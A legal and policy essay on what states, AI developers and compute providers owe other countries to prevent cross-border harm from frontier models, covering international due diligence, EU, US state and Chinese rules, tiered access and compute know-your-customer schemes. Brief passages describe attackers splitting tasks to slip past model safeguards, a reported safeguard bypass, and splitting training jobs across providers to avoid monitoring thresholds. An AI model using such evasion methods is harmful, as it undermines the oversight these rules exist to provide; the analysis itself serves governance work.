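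The same article requires less of B. An ordinary building permit for a data centre covers power, water and noise, but not what customers will run there. B would first have to find out which facilities on its territory hold enough chips to be a concern. It could then grant operating permits only to providers that know who their customers are and can disconnect them. Where private companies run the activity, the International Law Commission limits the state's duty to setting up and applying a suitable regulatory framework, so B would not have to inspect individual computing jobs.

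*From Compute to Coercion*, an abstract on covert influence and cyber operations that fall short of force, proposes a similar scheme. States would carry out whatever due diligence they owe by requiring compute providers to identify customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and make targeted suspensions. The rules would tighten with the severity and likelihood of harm, knowledge of the risk, and the provider's control over the customer or the work. The abstract does not claim that providers themselves owe other countries this duty under international law.

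Article 7 requires the state to base its decision on an assessment of the harm that the activity could do in other countries. The operator usually carries out the assessment, but the Commission presumes that the state will name an authority to evaluate the results and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. This would be a real change for D, because Anthropic itself decided that Mythos 5 fell short of its CB-2 threshold. Under Article 7 a public authority would have to check that decision, and D would be responsible if the check were careless. A simulated attack shows what a model can do, but D would also have to assess which other countries' hospitals and waterworks are vulnerable to such an attack.

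B will seldom see the model, but it can assess how many chips the data center holds, how well the operator knows its customers, whether a thief could copy the weights stored there, and how long it would take to cut off one customer.

The leading case on environmental impact assessment is *Pulp Mills* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina, and Argentina sued. The ICJ held that general international law requires an assessment where a proposed industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource. The assessment must come before the project starts, and monitoring must continue while it runs. The court left the content of the assessment to each state's own law.

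In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify but not its duties to prevent pollution. Argentina received a declaration of the breach but no money. A state can therefore breach its procedural duties even when its factory turns out to be clean. A "shared resource" in this judgment is something like a river, so the rule does not cover computing power just because it is shared in the everyday sense. The court's reasoning is easier to extend to computing power than the rule is, because a state that has never examined a risk can hardly show that its measures against that risk were reasonable.

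### Telling other states, and bargaining with them

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the state to notify the countries likely to suffer it and give them the technical information behind the assessment. The state must wait up to six months for their reply before deciding whether to authorize the activity.

Notifying each state likely to be affected and then waiting six months works for a factory near a border. But a hosted model sold worldwide is likely to affect nearly every country, and six months is twice the interval between Mythos 5 and its successor. The notifying state could send a common notice through an international organisation, which the commentary allows for continuing exchanges of information that concern many states. The waiting period would have to be shorter or start well before the developer finished training.

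Secrecy is a further difficulty, because Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and tells the other states as much as it can. The Commission has in mind a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the harm. For AI, the exception protects the recipient's neighbours as well as the sender, because a notice that explained exactly how a model had broken into a hardened operating system would show anyone who intercepted it how to do the same.

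B would have little to announce in advance beyond the existence of the data centre. It can contribute more under Article 12, which requires states to keep exchanging relevant information while the activity continues, because B's providers may notice patterns of abuse that D's developer cannot see.

E would most want Article 11, which lets a state that has received no notice but has reasonable grounds to fear harm request one, with a documented explanation. If the other state refuses, it must give documented reasons and, if E asks, enter into consultations. During the consultations, if E asks, it must also take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable time. A country without its own testers could base its request on published results, such as those of the UK's AI Security Institute.

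In consultations under Article 9, both sides must look in good faith for a solution that balances their interests, but the affected state has no veto. If they fail to agree, D may go ahead, though it must take E's interests into account and E keeps whatever rights it had. Article 10 lists what goes into the balance, and several of its factors bear on AI:

- **Risk and remedies.** The states compare the danger with the means of preventing or repairing the harm. This counts against publishing weights.
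- **Value of the activity.** The Commission compares the advantages for the state of origin with the potential harm to the other. With AI, E may benefit as well, since its hospitals can use the same model to find their own weaknesses.
- **Alternatives.** The states ask whether the operator could do the work elsewhere or by other means. A developer might give a model to vetted defenders before it offers the model to everyone. B might point out that a refused customer will simply rent chips in another country, which is an argument for common rules more than for having none.
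- **Costs.** The operator normally pays for prevention. If E wants more protection than D owes it, E may have to contribute.
- **E's own standards.** A country that imposes no safeguards on its own developers is badly placed to demand them from D.

The Commission does not give these factors fixed weights. D could consult patiently, reject every request and still comply, if it had listened and its precautions were otherwise adequate.

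### How much care is enough?

Authorities agree that due diligence requires more effort when the danger is greater. The Commission expects states to take much more care in making policy, and to enforce it more vigorously, for what it calls ultrahazardous activities, which seldom go wrong but do grave harm when they do. It also requires states to keep up with technology and to identify risky activities that nobody has yet recognised as risky. After a fire at a Sandoz warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not exercised due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry, even though no Swiss official had started the fire.

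*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) is an advisory opinion by the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) on what a state owes when it sponsors a company to mine the international seabed. Companies may not mine there without a state sponsor. The chamber said that the standard a sponsor must meet is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as knowledge improves. It expected prospecting to be less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than extraction. The equivalent for AI would be light rules for small models and strict rules for models that can break into hardened systems.

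In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice set out the elements of due diligence in more detail than before. A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. Its rules must cover both private and public operators. It must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, and take account of current international standards, some of which may come from non-binding texts. The duty also includes risk assessment, notification and consultation. The court called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent".

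*The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) summarises the climate standard as a duty on states to do their utmost. It is doubtful that this duty extends to AI. The court set such a strict standard because science had established the risk to the climate beyond dispute. The risk of AI-assisted pandemics is still open to dispute, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for attacks on poorly defended networks. Under the opinion's general rule, states must take more care when harm is more probable and more serious, so the standard changes with the evidence. At present, it would require more of D in cybersecurity than in biology, although a pandemic could kill far more people.

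In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), Eric Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that due diligence differs by field, that the *Tallinn Manual* sets a narrower duty for cyber operations, and that the court confined its stringent version to the environment. He fears that advocates will nevertheless apply the court's language to cyber operations, and that states would then have to monitor private networks and regulate companies they have so far left alone. A duty to notify would also probably have ruled out operations such as Stuxnet, the malware planted in Iran's nuclear facilities, so governments that conduct such operations have a reason to resist extending the court's standard to them.

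Jensen's legal point is right, and the opinion does not bind states even on the climate. But the court took the distinction between effort and result, and the test of what was reasonable in the circumstances, from its judgment on the Srebrenica genocide rather than from environmental law. Both can reasonably apply to AI wherever a duty to prevent harm exists, and so can the need for enforced laws. Compulsory impact assessment, advance notice with a waiting period, precaution as a legal obligation and the stringent climate standard rest on environmental treaties and cases, so states would have to accept them anew for AI. Jensen's worry about surveillance also applies less to overseeing a few frontier developers than to overseeing whole networks, because D can license a developer without reading anyone's messages.

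### What a state with few experts owes

A state cannot escape the duty to prevent cross-border harm by staying ignorant of the risk. The Commission asks what the state should have known, and the ICJ expects it to find out. A government that declined to collect reports from its developers would therefore be failing in this duty, whereas under the cyber norms a state may be safer if it does not look.

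The authorities agree less on how far a state's duty depends on its resources. The International Law Commission expects the care of a "good Government" and expects more of a rich, well-organised state than of a poor one, but even a poor state must exercise basic vigilance and monitoring. The ICJ adopted this view and added that a state that cannot obtain scientific information or act on it may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. The standard rises as a state develops. The seabed chamber was stricter. Poisel's *Deep Seabed Mining* emphasises that the chamber held developed and developing sponsoring states to the same high standard, whatever their finances. The chamber feared that mining companies would otherwise register wherever supervision was lightest, but it did let the precautions required vary with a state's capability.

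The difference makes some sense, because every country emits greenhouse gases but none has to sponsor a seabed mine. A large data centre resembles the mine, since a government invites it in and usually earns something from it. The seabed approach therefore seems fairer for a small host state, at least for the basics. B needs a register of large facilities, permit conditions on customer checks and records, an official who can be reached at night, and the legal power to order a disconnection, but it does not need its own laboratory for testing models. The provider can bear much of the cost. For the rest, B can rely on other countries' tests and, as Article 4 provides, ask a competent international organisation for help. That article does not oblige states that are neither the source nor the likely victims to assist.

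A country whose people only use foreign models over the internet has taken on much less than a host state, and the ICJ's allowance for limited capacity fits it better. Wealth does not guarantee technical capacity, but a rich host state with no AI specialists could hire some, and a court would probably expect it to.

### Two states compared

Two hypothetical countries, L and P, are equally rich, and each has one frontier developer and one large data centre. L has a licensing law, while P has voluntary pledges from its companies. In spring, outside testers publish evidence that both developers' newest models can take over a weakly defended hospital network, but both models stay on sale. In autumn, criminals use each model against a hospital in a third country, E.

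| Element | L: licensing, testing and incident powers | P: voluntary pledges only |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The regulator approved the model and can withdraw approval | The developer decided alone |
| Risk assessment | A public institute checked the developer's tests | The developer published a summary that no official had to evaluate |
| Notification and consultation | The law lets the regulator share findings with other states | The government can pass on only what the company volunteers |
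| New knowledge | The spring results triggered a review of the licence | The ministry read the results and asked the developer to consider them |
| Enforcement | The regulator can order a fix, fine the developer or suspend the model | The government can express disappointment |
| Data centre | Providers must identify customers and disconnect them on order | Providers have promised to do so where practicable |

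L has probably met the standard even though the attack succeeded. That would change if L had mostly failed to put its system into practice. For example, if the institute had employed three people and approved every application within a day, or if the spring review had ended without anyone running a test, E could cite *Pulp Mills*, which requires vigilance in enforcement.

P's best defence is that the International Law Commission allows "legislative, administrative or other action" and that its developer tested as thoroughly as L's. Even if it did, and the two models are equally safe, the duty belongs to the state, and P could neither check whether the developer was keeping its pledge nor act if it wasn't. P could not call the danger unforeseeable after the spring results. Its belief that pledges were enough would not settle the matter either, because due diligence, as Völkerrechtsblog quotes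 the ICJ, "should be determined objectively". If the companies' pledges followed a standard that other countries also accept, E could use them as evidence of what P ought to have required.

E might have been able to bring a claim before the autumn. On Völkerrechtsblog's reading of the climate opinion, a state that takes measures too weak for the risk may already be in breach, and only a claim for compensation requires proof that the failure caused harm. That is hard to reconcile with the general rule that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, unless the duty is to be diligent and not just to stop the attack. If E won on this basis, it could demand that P regulate. To be compensated for the hospital, E would have to show that a licence would have made a difference, and P would have a good argument that it would not, since the criminals got through L's safeguards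 as well.

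## What must model developers do?

In practice, a model developer must obey the law of its own country and of the countries where it sells, and otherwise owes only what it has promised. International law seldom binds companies directly. Treaties are agreements between states, and a company usually owes nothing under one until a state writes the duty into its own law. International criminal law binds individuals directly, but not companies. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal convicted directors of the chemical company IG Farben, but the company itself was never a defendant. A government that leaves AI safety to company pledges may be in breach of whatever duty it owes other states, but the companies run no such risk.

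### General standards for companies

The closest thing to a worldwide standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They ask companies to avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, and to try to prevent abuses directly linked to their products through a business relationship, even if the companies did not contribute to them. Companies should do this through "human rights due diligence", which means looking for possible harm, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. This management process is different from the due diligence that states owe one another.

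A customer who pays for a model and uses it to attack E's hospitals has a business relationship with the developer. Under the Principles, the developer should have looked for that risk before selling access, and should use whatever influence it has over the customer, such as the power to close the account. Under the Principles, companies should also address the most severe harms first, which should make catastrophic misuse a high priority for frontier developers.

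The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, updated in 2023, contain similar advice from about fifty governments, including the United States but not China. Under the Guidelines, each of these governments also runs a complaints office, called a National Contact Point, where E's hospitals could complain about the developer. The office can offer mediation and publish its views, but it cannot issue orders or award money, and the company can decline to take part.

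Neither document specifies how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep it off the market.

### The European Union

The strictest binding rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates general-purpose models and puts extra duties on developers of those with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than this number suggests, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide from the model-evaluation nonprofit METR, concludes that every company with a model above the threshold deployed in the EU is bound unless the Commission's AI Office decides otherwise. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that this applies wherever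 the company is established.

The developer must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and hardware from attackers, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power began on 2 August 2026, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

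The Act sets out these duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Developers that sign the Code can rely on it to show compliance, while those that don't, such as Meta, must do so another way. CMS explains that signatories must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before they put a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the voluntary Code demands extensive measures against malicious misuse, while the Act itself pays little attention to it.

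The Act has two limits that matter to an injured state. It tells developers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", so if E is outside the EU, the Act does not oblige them to consider its hospitals. This matters less in practice, since a filter that stops attacks on Spanish hospitals will generally stop the same attacks on Peruvian ones. The duties also depend on placing a model on the European market, although a model that its developer keeps in-house could still be stolen. CMS raises the question of whether the EU has any remit over Mythos, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners.

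### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

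Such a developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside assessors and protects its weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical incidents. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million.

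The law doesn't require developers to get official approval. A developer can publish the summary on the day it releases the model, and it can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise that requires transparency instead of giving the state control. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

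The law is also better suited to cyberattacks by runaway agents than to those directed by criminals. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The people behind the GTG-1002 spying campaign approved each important step. If criminals working the same way did more than $1 billion in damage, the developer could argue that the attack was outside the definition.

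New York and Illinois largely copied this model. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois's law has the same maximums and also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes as a first.

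Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* observes that all three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. But their penalties are small. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that private victims cannot sue under the Illinois act, though they may have other grounds for a claim.

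California may go much further. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws to set standards for independent AI auditors and create a register of them (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In November his administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Under the recommendations, officials could order an immediate shutdown given compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court afterwards. California has no such power today, and the recommendations need legislation (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

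### Voluntary review in Washington

The federal government has no comparable statute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) invites developers to submit their most capable models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified assessment of how well models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The assessment covers only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

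It is doubtful that this framework is fully voluntary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) argues that it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. That threat is credible, because in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) say that no government had enforced export controls against access to a running model before this order. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, also notes that OpenAI limited the first release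 of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Developers cannot easily tell what the US government expects of them. The detailed framework was still unpublished in August and reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with a briefing told Fortune that neither term had a clear definition (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

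The June order also matters for state responsibility because it showed that the United States can stop an American company from serving foreigners. The United States could therefore hardly tell E that it had no means of stopping an attack through a hosted American model. But it used that power for its own security, and Order 14409 does not require anyone to use it to protect E.

Congress could replace much of this state law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports under one national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. If it overrode the state laws, its value would depend on whether its requirements were at least as strict.

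### China

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. Much of the text concerns forbidden content. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. A provider that discovers a customer using the service illegally must warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep the records and report it to the authorities. This duty to intervene is more specific than any in California's law.

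However, the Measures do little to protect targets abroad, such as hospitals, because they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that served only foreign customers would have no obligations under them. They also set no capability threshold for biological or cyber risk.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they owe | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk on the EU market; presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
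| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | A public framework and compliance with it, risk summaries, incident reports, no false statements | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, with the same revenue line | Similar to California, plus any rules the new office makes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
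| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Access for the government for up to 30 days before release | None in the order; export controls are the unstated threat |
| China's Interim Measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment for some services, action against illegal use, reports to the authorities | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension; penalties under other laws |

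### What developers have promised

Sixteen companies, including American, European and Chinese developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. No single statute then covered all of them. Each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies were to publish frameworks covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

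The signatories only partly kept their promise to publish frameworks. A few more companies signed later, bringing the total to about twenty, but METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. The companies with the most capable American models did better. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of the forum, an industry body, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, describe how the company will test for them, and list the safeguards that apply once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level are examples of these thresholds.

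The promise to stop has held up less well. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for competition. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether Anthropic broke its commitment, and a breach would be hard to prove because each company defines "intolerable" for itself.

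The newest promise is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls, and an independent board committee will receive both sets of findings. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*).

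Outside assessment is a real addition for any signatory that had none. But none of the four layers mentions customers, the usual source of misuse, or requires a company to delay a model that fails. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length, including its concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

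Promises like these can become legally binding indirectly. If a large developer puts a Seoul promise into its published framework, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise until it amends the framework. This may tempt companies to promise less.

### Tiered access

A developer does not have to choose between releasing a dangerous capability to everyone and releasing it to no one. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing both reserve advanced hacking skills for approved users, since defenders need those skills to find weaknesses before attackers do. Such a scheme works roughly as follows:

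1. The developer tests the model and decides which capabilities to hold back, such as writing working attack code for unknown flaws.
2. Ordinary customers get a version whose classifiers block requests for those capabilities.
3. A security team that needs them applies, and proves who it is, whom it works for and which systems it may test.
4. The developer loosens the filters for that team's accounts, possibly for certain tasks only.
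5. It monitors what the team does. Scanning a network that belongs to somebody else would be a warning sign.
6. If it finds misuse, it narrows the access or closes the account. Since the weights never left its servers, this takes effect at once.

Under the third step, the GTG-1002 attackers would have needed documents or a stolen account to pass as security testers. An ordinary account might still allow some of the harmless-looking tasks they split their attacks into. The identity check is less likely to stop a dishonest employee of an approved company, so the monitoring in the fifth step matters at least as much.

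Biometric Update notes that each company sets its own criteria for whom to trust and when to suspend access. Applicants must also disclose sensitive details such as their nationality and employer. The system can also leave the most likely victims unprotected. Order 14409 directs American officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A hospital in E has no such help, and a developer in D may have no quick way to verify the hospital.

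### Telling a regulator before release

Most of these arrangements let the developer decide whether a government learns about a dangerous model before the public does. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University wants to change this. In a paper of 16 November 2026, which Biometric Update summarises, he argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone has committed an offence or had an incident to report, so laws that apply only after a crime or incident apply too late.

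Fusco proposes that a developer notify a regulator confidentially, assess and reduce the risk, and give different users different levels of access. These duties would apply only when a model has a serious cyber capability and there is foreseeable exposure, which roughly means that there are systems it could plausibly be used against. The developer would assess the model as it will be deployed, with its tools and safeguards, and reassess it after an update or a safeguard failure. Outside evaluators would have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep secret any findings that could help attackers. Fusco presents the proposal as a targeted layer of prevention rather than a licensing system, one that would spare small developers and security researchers most of the burden.

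Notice is less burdensome than licensing, and keeping it confidential addresses the concern that attackers could use a warning as a manual. Notice would also change D's legal position, because a government that has received one can no longer say that it did not know. But the usefulness of a notice depends on the regulator's powers. A regulator that could not delay the release might be unable to prevent the danger it had been warned about. Confidentiality also means that E would not be warned unless D's regulator passed the notice on, as the International Law Commission's articles on prevention would require for the activities they cover. And the developer would presumably be the first to judge whether its model was capable enough to need a notice.

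### Who should judge the thresholds?

Critics object that developers write the thresholds, run the tests and announce whether their own models have passed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's two auditing laws, told CBS News that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". The objection has some force even if every company is honest, because a developer that finds its model too dangerous loses sales immediately, while most of the harm from wrongly judging a model safe falls on other people, many of them abroad. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but the decision was close and the company had a commercial interest in the result.

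Developers can reply that nobody else knows the systems well enough. They see a model throughout its training, can test it without safeguards and know which tools bring out its full abilities. Governments often lack this expertise, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments are funding enough of it. Fixed legal thresholds also become outdated. According to projections cited by Crowell & Moring, the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and many of those will be far from the frontier.

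Developers' greater knowledge of their models is a good reason to have them run tests. But deciding how much danger other people should accept does not require knowing a model's internals, so that knowledge is a poor reason to leave the decision to developers. Developers are also partly responsible for the knowledge gap, since they control who gets access. The UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular both produced informative results on models they did not build. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

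Outside evaluators have their own incentives, however. A member of METR's staff told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose their own. This seems a better safeguard than the Accord's arrangement, which lets the company pick its auditor.

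A sensible division of labour would let developers propose thresholds and run the first tests, while a public authority decided whether the thresholds were strict enough and had someone other than the developer repeat the most important tests. The EU comes nearest to this because its AI Office can evaluate a model and demand changes, but often only after the developer has put the model on sale.

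## What must the owners and hosts of compute do?

Rules for developers do little about a customer who rents bare machines and chooses what model to run on them, so researchers have proposed giving compute providers duties too. Little of what they proposed has become law. The main American rules on renting out AI chips come from export controls, and they depend on where the customer's parent company is headquartered, regardless of what the customer is computing.

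### Four roles and a customer check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries for governments, as banks already do in fighting money laundering. Providers would protect the models on their machines from theft and record who rented how much compute. They would also check that customers are who they claim to be and that large jobs match their description, and would slow or cut off customers who break the rules.

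Providers can already do much of this. They keep billing records and can close any account, and they can check identities with some effort. Shutting down one model is harder, because a provider usually can't tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. Security is also a weak point. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider can keep out opportunists, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

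For country E, the records may matter most. They could link a rented machine to a name, which E needs for almost any legal claim, but they would not stop an attack on its hospitals.

Someone would also have to oversee the providers, because they may profit from the work they check. Google trains models on its own chips, and Amazon has close financial ties to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues suggest government spot checks and perhaps licences for providers.

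Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had earlier set out the identity check in more detail. *Know-your-customer rules* oblige a business to establish who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer wants the service for, before giving access. Under the scheme, the US government would:

1. set a threshold of compute above which the checks apply, and revise it as training becomes more efficient;
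2. tell providers what information to collect and which high-risk customers to report;
3. build up a staff in the Commerce Department to run the scheme;
4. persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

Egan and Heim argue mainly that a provider can end a rental at any time, whereas a chip maker can't recall a chip it has shipped or control what the buyer does with it. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would push those customers towards computing power that the United States couldn't see or cut off.

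A name and a credit card are weak evidence of who a customer is, since a well-funded criminal can set up a front company. For riskier customers, banks look for the person who ultimately owns or controls the business, and Heim and colleagues propose doing the same for the largest compute customers.

Both schemes are only proposals, and both focus on frontier models. Egan and Heim expressly exclude running finished models, which is what someone attacking E's hospitals would be doing.

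### Counting the compute

A provider can estimate the size of a job without reading any of the customer's data:

FLOP = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

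10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

This is roughly a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The customer's bill lists the number of chips and the hours. The provider can assume a utilisation rate or estimate it from counters on the chips, their power use and the traffic between them. Assuming 100% utilisation gives an upper limit, here 2.6 × 10^24.

Estimates of how many chips a training run needs depend heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But an H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation over the same period.

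A customer can hide a 10^25-operation training job by splitting it among ten providers, each of which sees only a tenth of it. Training a large model requires chips that are wired closely together, so the customer would probably use the providers in turn, training the model with the first for a month, then copying the partly trained weights to the second, and so on. Each provider's records would look like the example above. Money launderers similarly break a large payment into smaller ones that their bank doesn't have to report.

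Heim and colleagues want providers to measure how fast each customer computes as well as how much. A customer who rents 10,000 chips from each provider for three days keeps the total at each one low but computes at a speed few customers need. One who rents only 1,000 chips at a time avoids that check too, but takes ten months to finish. To catch the slower customer, providers would have to compare records or send them to an authority that adds them up. Comparing records raises questions of competition law and privacy, and Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on what competitors may share.

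### Harm that needs little compute

People who want to train a frontier model in secret must deal with splitting up the computing work, which someone who already has a finished model doesn't need to do.

By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each fragment of text it processes, so a model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per fragment. Even an attack that used a billion fragments would take only 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the 10^25 threshold designed for training. A single server with eight of the chips in the example could do this in about three days at 10% utilisation. These numbers are only illustrative, but they would have to be too low by a factor of tens of thousands for the attack to reach the threshold.

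In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the training thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice do not account for *inference*, the running of a finished model. Extra inference can make up for less training. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass would take perhaps only 10^24 if it could try many times or reason at length.

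*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) discusses three things a provider could monitor: the customer's identity, the content of the work and the pattern of computing. Only the last two show what the customer is doing, and of these only the pattern can be observed without reading data. Searching for software flaws can use a lot of inference, so a sudden rise might be a warning. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that such a rise would be unusual enough to stand out, and a bank testing its own software would produce a similar one. They think the methods work best together. If an automated filter flagged dangerous content while computing rose sharply, the provider might be justified in inspecting a few logs, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for the work.

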